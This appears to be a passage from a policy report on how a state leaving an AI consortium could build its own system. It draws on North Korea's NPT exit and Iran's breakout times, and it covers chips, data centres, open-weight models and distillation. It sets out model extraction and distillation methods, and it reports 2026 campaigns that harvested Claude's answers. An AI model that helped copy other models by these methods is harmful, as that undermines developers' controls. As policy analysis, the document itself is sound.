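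Within five days of the 2006 test, the Council adopted Resolution 1718. In the text quoted by Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament website, the Council demanded that North Korea return to the NPT and ordered it to act strictly in accordance with the obligations of the treaty's parties. The Council did not need to decide whether North Korea had left the treaty, because it could impose those obligations under the UN Charter in either case. Ahlström had observed before the test that the withdrawal brought North Korea no negative consequences. The 2006 sanctions do not really contradict this, because the Council imposed them for the test.

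### Where North Korea's knowledge came from

North Korea began training nuclear scientists about three decades before it joined the treaty. In 1956 it was a founding member of the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) at Dubna, near Moscow. It helped draft the institute's charter, and its scientists took part in research projects there, according to JINR's *Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK)*. Kim Il Sung University in Pyongyang has trained students and done research in the nuclear field since then, according to NTI's *Kim Il Sung University*. Soviet institutions trained North Korean engineers, and in 1959 Moscow agreed to supply a research reactor and help build the nuclear centre at Yongbyon.

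*Peaceful Origins of North Korea's Nuclear Programme in the Cold War Period* dates that reactor's start-up to September 1965, although other accounts give 1964 or 1967. It argues that North Korea first wanted nuclear technology for its industry, in imitation of the Soviet economy. In 1958, ten years before states first signed the NPT, more than 120,000 people visited a Soviet exhibition on peaceful nuclear energy in Pyongyang.

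A second, larger reactor at Yongbyon later produced the plutonium. Its designers finished by 1973, construction began in 1979, and it started operating in 1986. *North Korean Nuclear Facilities After the Agreed Framework* (Braun, Hecker and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a smaller version of the reactors at Calder Hall in England. The director of Yongbyon stressed to visitors from Stanford that his engineers had received no outside help. Bunn and Rhinelander say the engineers copied a British reactor whose design was public.

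The British government was more careful, telling Parliament in May 1993 that the two designs had generic similarities and that technical journals had published the British one. It said it did not know whether North Korea had used those publications (Hansard, 1993). Some accounts also connect the Yongbyon reprocessing plant with published designs from Eurochemic, a plant in Belgium that several European states owned jointly. That link is less certain, but if it is right, North Korea learned from a multinational project that it had never joined.

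According to the International Peace Institute, North Korea had its own uranium, trained scientists and engineers, and experience running nuclear facilities by the beginning of the 1980s. It joined the treaty only later.

NPT membership brought North Korea little more. The Soviet power reactors never arrived, and the Agreed Framework collapsed before the first key nuclear components of the replacement reactors were due. North Korea may have learned something from the IAEA, which it joined in 1974, allegedly to gain knowledge of reactor design. But a state could belong to the agency without joining the NPT, as North Korea did for eleven years. The reported help with enrichment came from Pakistan, which was outside the treaty.

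Bunn and Timerbaev claim that North Korea received useful assistance because it was an NPT member. Their examples are Soviet training in the 1950s, a Soviet research reactor and help from China. But the training and the reactor came long before North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, and Bunn and Timerbaev do not say when China helped.

The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) at Dubna is a better example of a state gaining knowledge from a joint body. Several governments ran the institute together, and scientists worked there and then went home. The charter says that members may use its results only for peaceful purposes, and JINR maintains that the work with North Korea conformed to its principles. Such a rule can cover a research result but is much harder to apply to a physicist's general training. It is uncertain how much the later weapons programme depended on people who had worked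 at Dubna.

### What North Korea kept

North Korea kept its nuclear knowledge, whatever the source, when it left the NPT. The treaty did not require it to give anything back, and nobody could have removed what its engineers knew. Bunn and Rhinelander doubt that even a duty to return foreign equipment would have had much effect, since North Korea had built the plutonium-producing reactor itself and probably fuelled it mostly with uranium from its own mines.

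The freeze shows how well such a capability can survive. The reactor at Yongbyon stood idle for eight years, yet its staff restarted it within weeks of the inspectors' departure, which surprised many analysts. According to Braun and colleagues, the staff said they had maintained the reactor throughout the freeze, and they still had fuel they had made before 1994. Nobody maintained the two larger reactors North Korea had been building when the freeze began. By 2007 the visitors from Stanford judged that both were probably beyond saving.

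North Korea had kept a working reactor and a stock of fuel as well as its people, so its quick restart does not show what knowledge alone can do. Without the equipment, the same engineers would have needed years to rebuild it.

### Did leaving make the weapon possible?

North Korea did much of the preparatory work while still a party to the treaty. It separated undeclared plutonium between 1989 and 1991. The fuel it unloaded in 1994 contained enough plutonium for four or five weapons, according to *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994). Many observers believed that North Korea had separated enough plutonium for one or two weapons before it withdrew.

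According to the IAEA's chronology, North Korea expelled the inspectors in the winter of 2002 to 2003, two weeks before it announced its withdrawal and while it was indisputably still a party to the treaty, though Bunn and Rhinelander and du Preez and Potter place the expulsion after the announcement. North Korea had removed the main practical barrier to producing plutonium before it left. With the seals and cameras gone, it could separate plutonium from the stored fuel perhaps within a few months, as the Nautilus Institute's *The DPRK Enrichment Program* (2003) warned.

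North Korea's promise to stop separating plutonium came from the Agreed Framework, which had already collapsed by the time the country withdrew from the NPT. The NPT itself did not require the freeze, since governments have usually read it as allowing members to separate plutonium for peaceful uses under inspection.

The withdrawal mattered legally because North Korea's safeguards agreement was to remain in force only while it was a party to the NPT. A valid exit would therefore also have ended the inspectors' right to return. The withdrawal may have mattered politically too, since a nuclear test by an acknowledged member would have been an obvious breach, and China might have found it harder to protect North Korea in the Security Council. But North Korea had already broken its obligations for years with modest consequences, and it could probably have built the weapon without formally leaving.

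### The treaty as a detector

Peh and Park argue that the NPT and the IAEA should be judged by whether they detect violations and report them to governments that can respond, because they were never designed to enforce compliance. They therefore reject the view of many critics that North Korea proves the treaty failed. By their standard, the system worked well in 1992 and 1993. Inspectors found the false declaration within months, although North Korea tried to conceal the evidence. The IAEA board's finding then gave the Security Council a basis for its demand that did not depend on any one country's intelligence service. The finding also helped the United States win support for the talks that led to the Agreed Framework, and the resulting freeze delayed the weapons programme.

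On this reading, other states learned more about North Korea's programme through its membership than North Korea learned about nuclear weapons. According to Peh and Park, Moscow had hoped for a result like this when it made the power reactors conditional on North Korea joining the treaty.

Peh and Park's argument is weaker for the years that followed. The Agreed Framework restricted inspectors almost entirely to the frozen facilities and postponed the wider search for undeclared activities. Peh and Park acknowledge that this kept the agency from finding the enrichment programme. Even in 1992 the inspectors had some help from American satellites, which had spotted the camouflaged waste sites. Peh and Park end their analysis in 2003 and treat the validity of the withdrawal as a political question outside their study. They therefore make a good case for inspections during membership but say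 little about what other states can do once a member has expelled the inspectors.

### What carries over to an AI consortium

North Korea's withdrawal provides almost no evidence about how far a state could get with knowledge from a joint body, because the NPT passed on so little nuclear knowledge. A consortium's shared advisor would exist to provide knowledge, so a departing member would take some with it, at least if it had asked useful questions.

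North Korea had its nuclear material, reactor and staff in place, and had expelled the inspectors, before it announced its withdrawal. A consortium member that planned to leave would probably also prepare before it gave notice, by collecting the answers it needed, hiring researchers and buying chips.

Cutting off benefits can also backfire. The suspension of fuel oil was meant to punish North Korea for cheating, but it removed one of the few things the country was getting from the deal, and North Korea ended its nuclear freeze within weeks. If a consortium stopped answering questions from a member it suspected of secretly training its own system, that member would lose much of its reason to stay. The consortium would at least have something valuable to withhold, which the other parties to the NPT mostly did not.

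A consortium could not leave a state's membership unclear for two decades, as the NPT has left North Korea's. NPT conferences meet only every few years and can put a nameplate aside, but the advisor's operator would have to decide every day whether to answer the state's questions. The founders would therefore need to name someone who could rule on membership quickly. They would also need to consider who could block the ruling. In Forethought's project, the United States could use its voting majority to protect a departing ally, much as China protected North Korea.

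The biggest difference is in verification. Inspectors could show that North Korea's declaration was false because plutonium is a physical material that leaves traces when it is produced, and the amounts a state declares have to match what inspectors measure. Inspectors could count advanced chips in much the same way.

A consortium might have a more exact record of the answers it had handed over than the IAEA ever had of North Korea's plutonium stock. But it would not know how many copies of those answers existed or what people had learned from them. A departing member could delete its archive in front of inspectors and keep another copy elsewhere, and no measurement would reveal the second copy.

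## Breakout, or how long a departing member needs to build its own system

North Korea could restart its reactor within weeks because it already had the reactor, the fuel and the staff. A state that left an AI consortium might know a great deal but own very few chips. The time it needed to build its own system would depend on whichever missing part took longest to obtain, which would often be something other than knowledge, such as chips.

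### Breakout and related terms

Breakout is a rapid, open or nearly open effort to gain a capability that an agreement forbids or reserves to a joint body. Breakout time is the time from the decision to break out until the capability works. Nuclear analysts usually use an earlier endpoint. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) gives the common meaning as the time a country would take to produce enough nuclear material for one bomb, which leaves out the time needed to build the bomb itself.

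A state that wants to avoid detection can use secret facilities instead, which analysts call sneak-out. Samore (2022), in *How Close Is Iran to the Bomb?*, adds creep-out, in which a state gradually expands its declared facilities while inspectors watch. In a consortium that bans large training runs, a member would break out if it started such a run in a known data centre, and sneak out if it hid the run. It would creep out if it kept adding chips and gave an ordinary commercial reason for each batch.

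Latency means having the ability to build something but not trying to build it. In *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, Levite and Dalton (2026) distinguish it from hedging, in which a state deliberately collects the capabilities for a weapon but does not make one. The most advanced hedgers are threshold states, which could have a nuclear device within roughly three to six months of deciding to build it. Japan has had many of the necessary capabilities since the 1970s and could probably develop nuclear weapons within months, but Levite and Dalton see little public evidence that it plans to.

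Most states that could build nuclear weapons have not done so. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, count 31 countries that developed the capacity between 1939 and 2012, only 10 of which acquired weapons. They call all 31 latent, whatever their intentions. Latency would probably be even more common in AI, because the chips that run ordinary commercial services can also train models. A rich member would have some latent capability without intending it, and the other members would find it hard to tell it apart from a member that was deliberately keeping open the option of building its own system.

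Withdrawal is a legal act that need not involve breakout. A member might leave a consortium to save money, as Spain did when it left CERN, and never build its own system. Another might break out while still a member. Withdrawal and breakout go together when a state leaves to escape a ban.

### Iran before and under the 2015 deal

The best-known estimates of breakout time concern Iran. In 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its uranium enrichment, which can produce either reactor fuel or material for weapons. In return it received relief from sanctions.

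The Arms Control Association puts Iran's breakout time at two to three months before an interim agreement in 2013, and Samore puts it at one to two months before the 2015 deal. The deal lengthened it to about twelve months for the first ten years. After that the limits would have loosened, and by the fifteenth year breakout time would have fallen back to a couple of months. The deal does not state the twelve-month figure. Brewer explains in *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* that American negotiators worked out which limits would produce it and bargained for those.

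The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits a year later. Estimates of Iran's breakout time fell to between three and six months by June 2020, and to a few weeks by August 2022.

More recent American estimates cover the time to build a complete weapon, so they are not directly comparable. According to *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, a May 2026 Reuters story in the Miami Herald, intelligence agencies put that time at three to six months before the American and Israeli strikes of June 2025 and at nine months to a year afterwards. Two more months of war in 2026 did not change the estimate. Much of the fighting focused on other targets, and as far as analysts knew, Iran still had its enriched uranium.

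Iran is also a real case in which retained knowledge shortened breakout time. Brewer noted in 2021 that Iran could reverse most of its breaches by removing machines and shipping material abroad, but that its engineers had meanwhile gained experience with more advanced enrichment machines. Western analysts had assumed that Iran would not trust those machines in a breakout, but now they thought it soon might. The 2015 limits would therefore no longer guarantee a breakout time of a full year. Iran International's *US Officials* reports that by February 2022 American officials expected a breakout time of less than twelve months even if the parties restored the deal.

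A state can lose some of this knowledge. Brewer argues that the killing of Iranian scientists and the theft of an archive of weapons research had probably made it slower and harder for Iran to design a weapon, even as its enrichment improved. *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that Iran could replace its lost experts over time. In *Managing the Dangers of Iran's Remaining Nuclear Capabilities*, Matthew Bunn (2026) thinks that the expertise of thousands of people, though damaged, "cannot be fully bombed away".

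### What the Iranian estimates leave out

The usual measure of breakout time omits the work of turning material into a weapon. Crisis Group's *Missing the point on Iran’s nuclear breakout time* (2015) estimates that this work takes a further six to eighteen months. A leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020 estimated that Iran would need six months to produce the material and about two years to build a bomb. One untested bomb would be a poor deterrent, and a state that wanted several would need more material and time.

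Breakout time is also an estimate of something that has not happened. Samore compares it to predicting an athlete's time in a race the athlete has never run. Crisis Group points out that experts with the same data reach different estimates, and that they usually assume Iran would avoid the technical problems that had troubled its programme for a decade.

A short breakout time also does not show that a state intends to break out. According to Crisis Group, Iran had for four years been less than six months from having enough material for a bomb, without making a dash for it. American intelligence agencies thought that if Iran decided to build a weapon, it would more likely use a secret site. Samore agrees that a secret site would be safer for Iran than an open dash if Iran could keep it secret, but foreign intelligence services had repeatedly exposed its earlier attempts.

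The length of a breakout matters mainly relative to how fast others can react. Crisis Group argued that American air strikes could begin within days, so it made little difference whether Iran needed six, twelve or twenty-four months. Robert Einhorn, a former American official, considered six months enough time to respond. A consortium would need more warning if its main response was to stop selling chips, because an export ban would not affect chips already delivered.

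Samore describes a "window of vulnerability" in which other states know about Iran's effort but Iran does not yet have the weapons to deter them. A state that left an AI consortium would have a similar window. It would have lost the advisor, its own system would not yet work, and the remaining members would know what it was doing.

### What a departing member would need

Nuclear analysts can measure breakout by the material needed for one bomb, but AI has no equivalent unit. A reasonable endpoint is a system about as capable as the shared advisor was on the day the state left. To build such a system, the state would need the parts in the table below, and the other members would have much more control over some than over others.

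| Part | Could the consortium hold it back? | Could it take the part away afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Largely, through export controls | Only if the state had agreed to this or could not prevent it |
| Power and buildings | Hardly, since a state can build them at home | No, short of an attack |
| Weights | Yes, if members never receive a usable copy | No |
| Methods | Partly, by keeping them from most members' staff | No |
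| Data | Only the private part, such as expert labels | No |
| Staff | Partly, by limiting the posts open to each member | No, though others could try to hire them |

The consortium would have the most control over chips, because few states have many of them. According to Abecassis and colleagues, in October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. China had 231,000, and the other six G7 members had only 79,000 between them. These totals will have grown since, but a typical member would still have to import most of the chips it needed.

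Chinese developers had been getting round the US export ban by renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, and the United States has moved to restrict this. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in the Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is one company's forecast, but it suggests that a supplier can slow even an experienced developer considerably, and a departing member might face the same restriction.

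The state would also need a data centre for the chips. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, tracks the construction of large American AI data centres through satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Its data show that they take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes one site, OpenAI's Stargate Abilene in Texas, which needs around two years, a few thousand construction workers and $32 billion for buildings and equipment. The fastest planned time for a gigawatt-scale site, the twelve months that Finke cites, is therefore close to a best case. The remaining members could also use satellite images to see what a former member was building.

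Besides buildings and chips, a departing member needs people who know how to use them. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that Meta struggled to reach the frontier, despite abundant computing power and data, partly because it lacked a critical mass of leading researchers.

### Starting from a free model

A departing member without a usable copy of the advisor's weights could start from an open-weight model, whose published weights anyone can download.

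Since January 2026, the best of these models have trailed the best closed models by an average of only four months on Epoch AI's general index of capability. Its previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months.

The gap is wider on some tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The United Kingdom's AI institute found a lag of four to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). An undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers cannot tune their models to questions they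 have never seen.

A departing member could therefore have a strong general model on the day it left, but that model might be behind the shared advisor by much more than four or even ten months. If the consortium had banned large training runs outside its own project, as MAGIC and Forethought's plan would, nobody would have released better open models in the meantime. Abecassis and colleagues also expect security agencies to push to end the release of the most capable models, with or without a consortium.

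The gap between the United States and China is another guide to how long breakout might take. Finke puts it at around seven months. Scher and colleagues put the nearest Chinese company about six months behind, and think the next closest country would probably take a couple of years to catch up. China has kept close with far fewer chips, so a large and experienced state might recover quickly after leaving. But Chinese developers have been training large models continuously, while a member that had relied on the advisor and obeyed a training ban would start with engineers who had not trained a frontier model for years, if ever.

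### A worked example

A simple model shows how these parts combine. Suppose that a departing member works on two tracks at once. Its engineers rebuild the training methods while its builders put up a data centre and fill it with chips. When both are ready, a training run takes three months. The breakout time is then the longer of the two tracks plus the training run:

breakout time = max(methods, hardware) + training run

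The figures here are invented, except for the 12 months the data centre takes. Rebuilding the methods from nothing takes 24 months, and retained knowledge cuts this to 9.

Without retained knowledge, the data centre is ready after a year but the engineers need another year to finish, so the breakout time is 24 + 3 = 27 months. With retained knowledge, the engineers finish first and wait three months for the data centre, so the breakout time is 12 + 3 = 15 months. Retained knowledge shortens the work on methods by fifteen months but the whole project by only twelve. More knowledge would not shorten the project further, because even a state that left with complete methods would have to wait for the data centre.

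The result changes a good deal with the time needed for hardware:

| Months until the hardware is ready | Breakout time without retained knowledge | Breakout time with it | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27 | 12 | 15 |
| 12 | 27 | 15 | 12 |
| 24 | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| 36 | 39 | 39 | 0 |

No developer has completed a frontier facility in less than four months, and Stargate Abilene needs about 24. The 36-month figure is for a hypothetical case in which export controls make the chips very hard to obtain.

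In this model, retained knowledge is worth most to a state that can get hardware quickly and nothing to a state that has to wait two years or more for it. A consortium that controlled the chip supply would have less reason to worry about what a former member remembered than about a member that already owned a large stock of chips, as founders would under the milder variant of Forethought's plan.

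### The advisor keeps improving

After fifteen months, the state in the example has a system as good as the advisor was when the state left. If the consortium has kept improving the advisor, the state is still fifteen months behind.

The departing member can close that gap only by improving faster than the consortium. If it makes eighteen months of progress, by the consortium's standard, in every twelve, it gains six months a year and needs another two and a half years to catch up. If it only matches the consortium's pace, it never catches up. Followers have some advantages, such as seeing which approaches worked, and this may be part of why open-weight developers stay within months of the frontier. But Abecassis and colleagues warn that gaps could widen dramatically once developers use AI to speed up their own research, and the consortium would have the better AI for that.

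How much the remaining gap matters depends on what the state wants to do. A system fifteen months behind may be good enough for running its hospitals and designing medicines without asking anyone's permission. But if the state has to defend its networks against another state that still has the advisor, such a system could be almost as bad as having nothing. AI differs from nuclear weapons in this respect, because a small nuclear arsenal can deter a state with a much larger one.

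### A member can prepare before it gives notice

The example also assumes that the state starts work on the day it decides to leave. If it had already built the data centre for a permitted purpose, it would need only twelve months, nine to rebuild the methods and three for training. If its engineers had also rebuilt the methods, only the three-month training run would remain.

Some of this preparation could be legal. According to Scher and colleagues, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. That is 1/250 of the limit in Forethought's draft treaty, so a member could train models of this size as often as it liked and keep its engineers in practice. MAGIC's limit of 10²⁴ would prevent this, but it would also forbid many useful models.

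A notice period also delays a prepared state more than an unprepared one. Suppose a state with retained knowledge starts building its data centre on the day it gives notice, and obeys the training ban until its exit takes effect. Construction takes twelve months, so a twelve-month notice period does not delay the state. If the state had prepared everything in advance, the same notice period would lengthen the wait from three months to fifteen. The prepared state is the more dangerous one, but notice delays it only if it obeys the ban while it waits, and the remaining members would have to be able to see whether it did.

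### Where the example is too simple

The two tracks affect each other. Engineers need chips to test their methods, so a state that waited 36 months for hardware could not finish rebuilding the methods while it waited, and its breakout time would be longer than 39 months. Better methods can also reduce the number of chips a state needs. Abecassis and colleagues cite DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier while spending less than the leading companies. If retained knowledge let a state train its system on chips it already owned, the state would not have to wait for a new data centre, and the breakout time in the example would fall to twelve months. This possibility is the model's most serious weakness, because retained knowledge could save time even where hardware appears to be the obstacle.

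AI tools could instead reduce the value of retained knowledge. If an open-weight model helped any state rebuild the methods from nothing in 12 months instead of 24, breakout would take 15 months with or without retained knowledge.

The example also ends too early, much as the Iranian estimates do, because a government could not yet rely on a newly trained model for advice. The state would still have to test the model for errors and unsafe behavior, and keep enough chips running to answer everyone's questions. Training runs can also fail, and a state attempting its first would be more likely to have to repeat it. Each repeat would add three months to the example's total.

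Finally, the model leaves out how the other members might respond. They might cut off the state's chip supply halfway through construction, hire its best engineers or offer it better terms to return. The state's own government might also lose interest, since the project would cost tens of billions of dollars before it produced anything. A state with a calculated breakout time of fifteen months might therefore never finish its system, or never start building it.

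## Answers already received

The breakout example assumed that retained knowledge would save a departing member fifteen months of work on training methods. Much of that knowledge would lie in the shared advisor's past answers, which the member could keep on its own computers. The value of these answers would depend on their type. The holder of a mathematical proof needs nothing more from the advisor. Instructions are useful only to people with the right skill and equipment. Forecasts and negotiating assessments go out of date. Some answers help their holder build a better AI system, and these can include answers that are also useful for something else.

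### A complete answer

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. In *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, the science reporter 许 (2026) uses switches to explain the puzzle that the hypothesis concerns. Each rule in a list names three switches and a position for each, and a setting of all the switches satisfies the rule if at least one of the three is in its named position. The task is to determine whether any setting satisfies every rule. Ten switches have about 1,000 possible settings, and a few hundred have more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

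Researchers knew methods faster than trying every setting, but the time these took still grew exponentially. The hypothesis is that this is true of every possible method, which would need at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for n switches, where c is some fixed number above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. The exponent in that running time grows roughly like n × log log n / √(log n). That expression divided by n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the algorithm needs fewer than 2ᶜⁿ steps for large enough puzzles, however small c is.

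The result spread almost at once. OpenAI published it with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. By 28 October its competitor Anthropic had released its own paper, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. A month later, according to Cook (2026), Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page elementary proof in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. They had used ChatGPT extensively to explore approaches, but the main ideas were their own.

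Impagliazzo found OpenAI's first version of the answer completely unreadable, and he, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT prepared a clearer one before its release. A state with an archive of difficult answers might need specialists this skilled to understand them. Once the specialists understood the answers, the state would need no further contact with the advisor.

Reading the proofs did not give people the ability to find such results. Fortnow (2026) points out in *Reading Messy Proofs* that OpenAI had not released the model behind the mathematics it published earlier that month. That release contained 722 manuscripts solving 372 major open problems, yet the AI had solved under 10% of the problems OpenAI gave it, according to Fortnow (2026) in *Open No More*. A state with all 722 manuscripts would have 372 solutions but could not give the model another problem. Anthropic clearly had a comparable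 ability, since it produced a refutation too.

A complete answer can also be useless in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the algorithm tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, predicts that no version of it will ever beat the best programs already in use. The refutation matters to theorists, who had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. A consortium would lose little of practical value if a departing member took this answer with it. It would lose much more if the answer were a fast new method for designing medicines or a flaw in a widely used cipher, and a state could keep either just as completely.

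### Instructions and advice that goes out of date

Suppose the advisor gave a member a full recipe for making the most advanced computer chips. The recipe would require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip and which only ASML, a Dutch company, sells. A departing member without those machines could not use the recipe, and even with them its engineers might find that the text left out much of what they needed to know. If the state obtained the machines eight years later, it could still try the recipe, although by then the remaining members would probably have a better process.

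Forecasts lose their value faster. In 2022 Fortnow thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of an informal proof and checking it. Less than five years later, AI was finding the proofs itself. Fortnow could revise the forecast because new evidence kept arriving, but a departing member would have the old forecast and no advisor to update it.

A negotiating assessment can go out of date in a day. If the advisor judged in March that a neighbouring government would accept a certain fishing quota, an election in June could make that judgement worthless. If the neighbour was still in the consortium, it could ask for a fresh assessment of the departing member. The old file could then do harm if officials kept trusting it. Some of its contents would last longer, such as an account of the neighbour's permanent interests or of how to weigh the evidence.

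### How a model learns from another model's answers

Answers can help a state build its own AI system in two ways. First, some answers are about AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Alibaba used Anthropic's Claude models to help it develop its infrastructure for building models and to study new designs. A consortium member could ask the shared advisor for similar help, and if it received that help, it would keep the resulting code.

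The other way is distillation, in which the answers become training material. It usually goes as follows:

1. Developers collect questions.
2. A strong model, the teacher, answers them.
3. The developers throw out answers that are wrong or badly written.
4. They train another model, the student, on the remaining pairs of questions and answers.
5. They test the student on questions it has not seen.

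In the fourth step, the student predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. After each prediction, the training software changes the student's weights slightly to make the teacher's actual token more probable. Over a whole answer, it tries to reduce this sum:

loss = − Σ log p(teacher's next token, given the question and the answer so far)

If the student gives the teacher's token a probability of 0.1, that token adds about 2.3 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9, it adds about 0.1.

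Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave the method its name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They trained a student network on all the probabilities in the teacher's output as well as its final choice. Given a handwritten 7, a teacher may assign a small probability to 1 and an even smaller one to 8, and from these the student can learn how digits resemble each other. On 10,000 test images, a small network made 146 errors after ordinary training but only 74 after learning to match a large network, which made 67. The student could also learn about a digit it had never seen. When they removed every 3 from its training images, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test once they had corrected one setting.

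A year later, Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) that outsiders could copy a commercial model by querying it. The simplest models they copied combined d inputs using d + 1 hidden numbers and returned an exact probability. Each answer therefore gave one equation, and d + 1 suitable answers were enough to solve for every hidden number. The team copied one model on Amazon's service with 650 queries. Nobody can recover a present-day language model this way, because it has billions of weights and returns text. A new model trained on its answers learns to imitate them but does not obtain its weights.

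Imitation gave rather shallow results at first. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained student models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the students' output, but the students had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style. On tasks that the training answers did not cover well, they closed little of the gap in ability between them and ChatGPT.

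Students did much better once the training examples included the reasoning the teacher writes out before its final answer. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained a student on only 1,000 questions, with reasoning from a Google model. The training raised the student's score on a 30-question mathematics competition from 8 correct answers to 15, while the teacher got 18.

DeepSeek trained student models on about 800,000 examples made with its own R1 model, according to its report on R1 (2025). A student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on the same competition, against R1's 79.8%, and also trailed R1 on science questions and programming. When DeepSeek trained a model of that size by trial and error, without R1's answers, it reached 47%. A student with only 1.5 billion weights scored 28.9% after training on the same 800,000 examples, so a departing member would also need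 a good model to start from. It could download one, but distillation would still not give it all of the teacher's ability.

### What developers reported about their rivals in 2026

Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute in 2026 was about companies distilling competitors' models without permission. In February, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek's staff had systematically harvested its models' outputs, according to Just Security. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese laboratories. An exchange is one request and the model's response. In June, Anthropic told two senators that people linked to Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses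 Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026).

Its September report gave larger totals, but for periods of very different lengths. The daily averages in the last column make the totals easier to compare.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
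| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Three American security agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies on 8 September. China's commerce ministry called the claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

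The totals probably overstate how much training data the companies obtained. Anthropic says that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it already had, and that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of Claude's responses on to their own customers. But a company may not need that many exchanges, because Anthropic found in its own research that distillation brought significant gains in areas such as coding and logical reasoning with fewer than these campaigns collected.

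An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) reports both views and notes that distillation can neither reproduce a leading model's full capabilities nor remove the need for advanced computing power.

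If the official is even partly right, China is a less reassuring guide to breakout than it looked. Chinese developers have stayed about half a year behind the frontier while collecting fresh answers from American models. A departing member would have a fixed archive of answers that grew older every month. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who had trained a model on OpenAI's answers, warned that heavy use of distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

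### A government's archive as training data

A consortium member would collect its answers openly and by right. Each record would pair a question with the advisor's answer, which is all the fourth step of distillation requires. The Shanghai researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages for training an Alibaba model. They then no longer needed o1 for the same material. A government could use its own files the same way. It might have an advantage, because it would know which advice had worked. If engineers had followed an answer and the power grid had recovered, the answer was probably good.

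A member could easily collect a large number of answers. If 5,000 officials each asked twenty questions a day on 250 working days a year, they would collect 25 million answers annually, and would match DeepSeek's 800,000 examples in eight working days. Many of the questions would be near-copies of each other, though, and ten thousand answers about the same tax rule would teach a model little more than one answer would.

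The range of topics therefore also matters, although the evidence conflicts on how much. Gudibande and colleagues found that student models improved mainly on the tasks their training answers covered. Anthropic found that distilling a frontier model could help produce dangerous abilities in biology and cyber operations even when the collected exchanges contained little about either. The most likely explanation is that the 2023 students copied ordinary chat answers, whereas the newer campaigns sought out the model's reasoning. A student that learns to break down a hard problem can use that skill on many subjects. If so, removing sensitive topics from a member's archive would protect the consortium less than its founders might expect.

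They could also hide the advisor's reasoning. Anthropic tested this with students of Claude Opus 4.8, and the financial journalist 许 (2026) reports the scores in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. A student trained on the full reasoning solved 80.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning solved 71.8%. Hiding the details clearly lowered the score, but the student trained on summaries could still program well.

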